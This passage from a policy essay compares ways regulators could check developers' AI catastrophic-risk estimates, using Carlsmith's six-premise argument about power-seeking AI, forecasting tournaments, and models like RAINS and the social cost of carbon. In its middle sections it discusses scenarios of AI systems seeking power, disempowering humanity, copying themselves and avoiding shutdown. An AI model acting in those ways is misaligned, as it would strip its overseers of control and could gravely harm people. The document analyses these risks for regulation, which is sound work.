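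The audit also covers whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, which is a separate question from whether the risk is acceptable. If the developer promised in its framework to keep the yearly chance of catastrophe below one in a million, the auditor would have to examine how it reached its estimate. If it promised only to keep risk "low", the auditor would have much less to check. A number would also be easier than a word like "low" to prove false under the Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A cautious lawyer would probably advise a developer to avoid numbers, although the Act protects reasonable statements made in good faith.

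State officials see less than the auditor. The developer publishes the audit report with redactions and sends the same redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The agency also receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, as in California. The Act does not let the agency demand a working calculation, although the attorney general might obtain one as evidence in a lawsuit. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million penalty is at most 0.6% of yearly revenue for any company subject to these duties.

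### Who models, who audits and who sets the limit

These laws leave nearly every role to the developer. Reactor regulation divides the work differently, and a regulator could also take on the modelling itself:

| Arrangement | Who builds the risk model | Who checks it | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state AI laws | The developer, if it wants one | In Illinois, an auditor hired by the developer | The developer |
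| American reactors | The plant owner, with a second model at the NRC | Peer reviewers, then NRC staff | The NRC |
| Regulator-led | The regulator, using the developer's test results | The developer and outside experts | The regulator or legislature |

The state laws are the cheapest arrangement for the government and the easiest to adapt when the technology changes. But a company that profits from a release is badly placed to decide how much risk other people should bear, so setting that limit is the role it makes least sense to leave with the developer. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, though they encourage companies to experiment with their own in the meantime.

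Reactor regulators save effort by relying on peer review. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* explains that if a reactor owner's basic risk assessment meets the guide's requirements, staff can skip an in-depth review of it and concentrate on key assumptions and the peer reviewers' concerns. This works because the industry has an agreed standard for what a risk assessment must contain. AI has no such standard, so for some years an AI regulator would itself have to check far more of each risk model.

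If the regulator builds the risk model, the developer can skew fewer of the inputs, but Koessler and colleagues point out that each side has knowledge the other lacks. Companies know what their systems can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about the number, skills and motives of attackers. It would therefore be sensible for the regulator to supply the limit and the figures for attackers, the developer to supply test results and evidence about its safeguards, and an independent reviewer to run the combined model.

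Illinois could move towards this with fairly small amendments. It could define "machine-readable" to include the formulas and inputs behind any numerical estimate, let the agency see the unredacted audit report, and have auditors assess the estimate as well as compliance. The Act already makes large developers pay the state's costs of administering it, so a similar fee could fund auditors the state chooses.

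## When the parties still disagree

A regulator could check every formula and input in a developer's risk model and still disagree with the developer about releasing an AI system. In the invented example, where the expected loss is $12.96 million a year and the limit is $10 million, they might disagree about a fact, such as how many attempts each attacker makes. They might also agree on every fact but disagree about values, such as whether to count victims in other countries. If a quarter of the victims live in the regulator's country, the loss there is $3.24 million, which is below the limit, and no measurement can settle whether the other victims should count. Or the regulator might not trust the developer because it suspects that the developer misreported its test scores.

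A runnable file is most useful for disputes about facts. In disputes about values, people can use it to work out what each choice implies, but they still have to choose. It helps least with disputes about trust, because the calculation will run even if someone enters a false test score.

### Six premises and twelve reviewers

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote an argument about AI in a form that other people could fill in with their own numbers. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 in which AI systems take power from humanity. He split it into six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

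1. **Timelines:** it becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works.
2. **Incentives:** people have strong reasons to build them.
3. **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. **Failures:** some of these systems seek power and do at least a trillion dollars of damage.
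5. **Disempowerment:** they go on to disempower nearly everyone.
6. **Catastrophe:** this permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe, roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith's own probabilities multiply to about 5%. Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review a draft, and twelve reviewers let it publish their estimates. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The table gives some of the answers as percentages.

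| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
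| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

Sharing a structure didn't bring the twelve reviewers to similar overall estimates. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the highest, more than 77%, which is over three million times Thorstad's. Half of the reviewers were at or below 2%.

Comparing their estimates premise by premise shows where Thorstad and Carlsmith disagree. Thorstad's overall estimate is more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and most of that gap comes from two premises. He thought it 400 times less likely that alignment would be difficult in Carlsmith's sense, and 80 times less likely that failures would lead to disempowerment. Discussing timelines would therefore do little to narrow the gap.

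Wallace and the software engineer had the same total for almost opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070, while the engineer expected them but thought society would learn from early accidents. If someone built them tomorrow and the other answers stayed the same, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17%, but the engineer's would be only 2.5%. If both had written only that the risk was "low", nobody could have predicted that their estimates would diverge.

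Unlike the other premises, Carlsmith's sixth, that humanity's permanent loss of control would be a catastrophe, depends partly on what one thinks is good, as well as on what the AI systems would do with the world. One reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave it a 50% probability, in part because the systems' values might be better than human ones. Carlsmith considers the question largely ethical, and gave that as a reason not to defer to the superforecasters' 40%. Multiplying the superforecasters' median probabilities for the six premises gives about 0.2%. Replacing their 40% with Carlsmith's 95% would raise the result to 0.5%, still only a tenth of his overall estimate, so most of their disagreement is about facts.

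### Whether the chain favoured low answers

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares's main complaint about method is the multiple-stage fallacy, the tendency of a long chain of steps to push uncertain people towards a low total probability. His test for this is to write a chain for the opposite conclusion too. In his example, humanity's survival might require at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% gets only a 22.5% chance of survival.

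Carlsmith replied that some arguments do require several separate things to be true, and that a good breakdown shows how many. He also pointed out that humanity might survive without all three of the conditions Soares listed, which makes that list too pessimistic. The choice of conditions is therefore a claim about the world that a critic can dispute.

A few people gave enough numbers to show roughly how large the effect was. Soares got 77% from a version with three premises and 69% when he filled in all six. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, while the median of their overall estimates was 1%. All three differences are in the direction Soares predicted. None of them isolates the effect, since Kokotajlo may have been counting catastrophes outside the chain, and a product of medians needn't equal the median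 of the products. The chain probably lowered the totals, but the largest difference is a factor of five, which doesn't explain why people disagreed by a factor of millions.

### Eight weeks of argument

Carlsmith's reviewers mostly worked separately. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether people would converge if they argued at length. Readers of the results of its earlier tournament had suggested that the forecasters disagreed because they hadn't properly engaged with each other's arguments.

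In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023 they recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant.

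The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which here meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimates were:

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Little of even this small change came from the arguments. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem.

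The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds about 2100. The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

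That sounds hopeless, but part of it is arithmetic. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both think there is a 10% chance that testers will find the dangerous abilities. If the testers do, the worried forecaster would go to 38% and the sceptic to 10%. If they don't, the two would go to 18% and 0%. The average gap afterwards is:

$0.1 \times 28 + 0.9 \times 18 = 19 \text{ points}$

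This is exactly the gap they started with, even though a positive result would raise the sceptic's estimate tenfold. A consistent forecaster's estimate is already an average of what they expect to believe later. Two consistent forecasters can usually expect a question to bring their estimates closer only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. So the 5% is a poor measure of how far evidence could change anyone's estimate, though it shows that neither side expected the next few years to settle the matter.

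Some of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The worried group put the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. An editable file can't do much about that distrust, because someone who distrusts long arguments will also distrust a long calculation.

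For a regulator, the more important finding may be that the two groups could have agreed on policy, because a factual dispute doesn't need resolving when every answer leads to the same decision. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The sceptics' 0.12% by 2100 is about 1 in 64,000 a year, far above the illustrative safety case objective of 1 in ten million a year. The objective covers one AI system and the forecast covers all of them, but even divided among a hundred systems, the sceptics' estimate would exceed the objective.

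### Whose forecasts to trust

If two groups can't agree, a regulator might favour the one with the better record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 questions to resolve from the institute's 2022 tournament. The superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI. On average, they gave a probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four benchmarks, compared with 24.6% for the experts. The superforecasters also gave only a 2.3% chance that AI systems would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it happened.

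Across all the tournament's subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy on these questions wasn't clearly related to beliefs about existential risk. The record is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' expectations of slow AI progress, but it doesn't show which group is right about catastrophe.

Trust also affected what participants expected to learn. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this was probably because a respected colleague's change of mind would indicate new evidence, though it might also reflect a wish to conform. Carlsmith, too, had to decide how far to trust others, in his case the superforecasters. Their written reasons hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to defer to their numbers alone, so he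 changed his estimate only a little.

Events seem to have changed minds more than argument has. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares ratings that the same people gave nine months apart, on a ten-point scale, of how much AI will affect society by 2040. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved. The question was about impact in general, on which the groups were already close, so the result is only weak evidence of what would happen with catastrophic risk.

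In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in such collaborations said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and most of the others called it complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but they often learned when it applied and when their opponent's did. Developers and regulators should not expect much more than this from sharing a risk model. Similarly, the review of the *AI 2027* forecast settled only what the code did.

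### Acid rain

Shared models have helped negotiators more when they needed to settle practical details. Sulphur from power stations in one European country falls as acid rain in others, so governments had to agree who would cut emissions and by how much. In 1984 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), an Austrian research centre in which countries from both sides of the Cold War took part, developed a computer model called RAINS.

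RAINS linked the production of pollution, its movement through the air, and the environmental damage it caused. *Acid Rain*, a book chapter on the project, explains that a policymaker could choose a country's future energy use, a way to control pollution, and a measure of environmental damage, and see the consequences. The users therefore made the political choices, and the scientists supplied the links between those choices.

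An invented example shows why this helped. Suppose two countries pollute the same forest. Country A can cut sulphur for $500 a tonne, and 40% of its sulphur lands in the forest. Country B can cut it for $300 a tonne, but only 10% of its sulphur lands there. Keeping a tonne out of the forest costs $1,250 in A and $3,000 in B, even though each tonne cut is cheaper in B. If the goal is to keep 1,000 tonnes out of the forest, A can meet it alone for $1.25 million, while equal cuts by both countries would cost $1.6 million.

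Negotiators who accept these figures can stop arguing about where the sulphur goes. They still have to decide whether A should pay the whole cost, which is a question of fairness. But they know that agreeing would save $350,000, and B could offer to pay part of the cost.

IIASA's *The RAINS Model* describes RAINS as the first computer model at the centre of negotiations for a major environmental agreement, the 1994 deal in which 35 countries limited sulphur dioxide. According to IIASA's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*, the negotiators used the institute's cost-effectiveness approach to guide how they divided the cuts. A successor model, GAINS, informed the 2012 revision of a later agreement that covered several pollutants.

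IIASA also claims that nobody could have negotiated a deal covering several pollutants without a model like RAINS, but the institute isn't a neutral judge of that. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that governments took their first step against acid rain in 1985, and agreed on a convention to protect the ozone layer, without an integrated model. So a shared model isn't necessary for an agreement, though it probably becomes more useful as the agreement gets more detailed.

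RAINS had advantages that most AI risk models lack. Its owner wasn't one of the negotiating governments. The convention on air pollution had its own scientific bodies, and IVL, a Swedish environmental research institute, credits constant exchange between scientists and policymakers with building trust. Countries set up monitoring networks and trained their own experts, so a government that doubted a figure for its territory had people who could check it. Poland's meteorological institute, for example, was a major collaborator on the project. The negotiators also already wanted to reduce pollution, and they used RAINS to work out how.

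### Mining the seabed

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has built a shared model for a harder negotiation, over what companies should pay to mine the deep ocean floor. Under the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority manages the minerals there on behalf of humanity, and its members have to decide the payments. MIT Materials Systems Laboratory's *Development of an Economic Model* (2022) examines how different payment rules would affect both the companies and the Authority.

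The choice between a royalty and a profit share determines who bears the risk of low metal prices. Suppose a mine sells $1 billion of metal a year and costs $700 million to run. A royalty of 6% on sales and a 20% share of profits would each raise $60 million. If prices fell by 20%, the royalty would still raise $48 million, but the profit share would raise only $20 million. If prices rose by 20%, the royalty would raise $72 million and the profit share $100 million. A delegate who wants a steady income and one who wants a share of any boom can agree on these figures and still choose different rules.

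By then several groups had produced models with conflicting results, and the MIT researchers tried to find out why. An International Seabed Authority (2022) document describes how they sent each team the same questions and followed up by phone and email. They then built copies that reproduced the results of four models, and used these to look for the assumptions behind the differences. The four models were quite similar in structure, since all of them added up a mine's future income and costs and gave less weight to later amounts. This is a good way to handle rival models because it gives the parties a list of assumptions to check instead of an argument about which team to believe.

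Outsiders could also join in. In *Something is bothering me about the Economics of Deep-sea Mining*, Thaler (2024) questioned whether mining would be as profitable as the figures suggested. Thaler later added a note that an updated financial model made more sense and involved less money.

However, delegations from 169 countries were still negotiating the mining rules at the time. The MIT work is evidence that a neutral analyst can explain why models differ, but weaker evidence that doing so produces a deal. Many objections to seabed mining concern the environment, and a better estimate of profits won't resolve the objection of someone who thinks nobody should mine the seabed.

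### The price of a tonne of carbon dioxide

American climate policy shows what can happen when one party to a dispute owns the model. Officials used the social cost of carbon to weigh the cost of a regulation against the climate damage it would prevent. Friedman, a climate reporter, gives the figures for the Obama administration and Trump's first term, and Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, gives the later ones:

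| Administration | Value per tonne |
|---|---|
| Obama | $42 |
| Trump, first term | Under $5 |
| Biden | $190 |
| Trump, second term | None, unless a law plainly requires one |

A rule that cut emissions at a cost of $30 a tonne would be worth adopting under Obama's figure or Biden's, but not under Trump's. A rule that cost $80 a tonne would be worth adopting only under Biden's.

Climate science didn't change nearly enough between 2016 and 2018 to explain a fall from $42 to under $5. The first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States, and it discounted future damage more steeply. Discounting means counting a loss for less the later it comes. If a tonne of carbon dioxide will do $1,000 of damage in 100 years, then at a discount rate of 3% a year, that damage is worth this many dollars today:

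$\dfrac{1{,}000}{1.03^{100}} \approx 52$

The next table repeats the calculation for other rates, and for a regulator who counts only damage within its own country, assumed to be a tenth of the total.

| Discount rate | Worldwide damage | Domestic damage only |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $138 | $13.80 |
| 3% | $52 | $5.20 |
| 7% | $1.15 | $0.12 |

The highest value is about 1,200 times the lowest, though all six are based on the same estimate of physical damage. If new research doubled that estimate, each value would only double.

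Deciding whose damage to count is a choice about values, and perhaps also about diplomacy, since other countries may cut their emissions more if the United States does. For the discount rate, economists can look at interest rates to see how people trade present money for future money, but how much to care about people who aren't born yet is an ethical question. The Biden administration reached $190 by going back to counting worldwide damage, discounting the future less, and using newer research on climate damage. Anyone who saw only the change from $42 to $190 couldn't tell how much of it came from science.

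The second Trump administration stopped using the social cost of carbon almost entirely. Chemnick (2025) reports in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* that in May 2025 Jeffrey Clark, the White House's acting head of regulation, told agencies that the occasions for using the figure would be "zero to none". The guidance, as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric*, criticizes the figure for "logical deficiencies, a poor basis in empirical science, politicization". A month later, according to Chemnick, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed repealing limits on power plants without putting a monetary value on the resulting climate damage.

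Leaving out the number has the same effect as setting it to zero, because a harm without a price adds nothing to the total in a comparison of dollar costs and benefits. The complaint about politicization still has some merit, because a number that moves between under $5 and $190 with elections does look political. Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone* even argues that losing the number may be good for future climate policy.

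In February 2026 the administration went further and revoked the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the basis for regulating them (PBS, *Trump, EPA's Zeldin announce end of scientific basis for U.S. action*, 2026). By then the two sides disagreed about whether the government should regulate carbon dioxide at all, and a better estimate of the social cost of carbon could not have settled that.

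RAINS worked and the social cost of carbon failed partly because of who controlled them, but also because governments used them for different purposes. RAINS had a neutral owner, and European governments used it to divide up cuts they already wanted to make. The White House controlled the carbon figure, and American officials used it to help decide whether to act, against determined opposition. A neutral institute might have kept the American figure steadier, but a hostile administration could still have ignored it.

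Still, an AI regulator could copy some of what made RAINS credible. It could give the shared file to a body that neither sells AI systems nor decides on their release, and let developers and critics check the inputs they know best. It could also separate the factual inputs from the settings that express values, such as whose losses count and how much to discount future losses. A new government could then change those settings openly without altering the estimates of what attackers do.

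### Objections to numbers in politics

One objection is that numbers hide value choices. The carbon figures support this, since few people who heard "$42 a ton" would have known what discount rate it was based on. Carlsmith's sixth premise is a milder example, because an ethical judgement is multiplied in as if it were another forecast.

But the same choices are harder to see in prose. A developer that calls a risk "low" has decided whose losses count, but a reader can't tell from the word what the developer decided, much less change it. With a runnable file, a critic can switch from domestic to worldwide losses and show the public how the result changes. The objection is a good reason to publish results under several sets of values instead of a single total, but not to go back to describing risks only in words.

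A single number can also hide how little is known. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's CSET, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have one on each of three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. The paper recommends reporting both numbers, calling the lower one "belief" and the higher one "plausibility". A regulator could do the same when checking an expected loss against a limit. If the limit is $10 million, and the evidence establishes an expected loss of at least $4 million but can't rule out $30 million, nobody knows whether the limit is exceeded. Someone must then decide who should bear the burden of proof, which is another choice about values.

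Another valid objection is that calculations exclude people who can't build or edit them. Making the file public does little for someone who can't open it. Thaler could challenge the seabed figures because he was comfortable working with them, but a union or a community near a data centre might not be. The regulator could pay an analyst to run the changes such groups ask for, much as a court provides an interpreter. But this helps only people whose objection can be expressed as an input. Someone who thinks a company has no right to impose the risk, however small the risk is, has nothing to enter in the file, so the regulator has to hear that argument separately.

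The most serious objection is that a model can turn a political dispute into a technical one. Opponents of climate regulation attacked the social cost of carbon as bad science, and its defenders had to spend their time arguing about discounting when the real dispute was over whether to limit emissions. The same could easily happen with AI. A developer that wants to release a system could keep a regulator busy for months by disputing the model's estimate of the number of attackers, and so could a campaigner who opposes release under any conditions.

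A regulator can limit this by asking each side, before the review starts, what result would change its mind. If a developer would release the system whether the result was $8 million or $80 million, or a critic would oppose it in both cases, their disagreement isn't about the calculation. The adversarial collaboration asked similar questions, which helped show that the two groups had different main uncertainties. People may not answer truthfully, but a company that has named $10 million in writing will find it awkward to accept $13 million later.

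Removing the numbers wouldn't end such disputes, and it would take away one of the few ways to check politicians' claims. When President Trump announced the repeal of vehicle emissions standards in February 2026, he said it would save Americans $1.3 trillion. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026) reports that the administration's own analysis also listed costs, which exceeded $1.4 trillion at the high end. Anyone could compare the two figures because the government had to publish the second.
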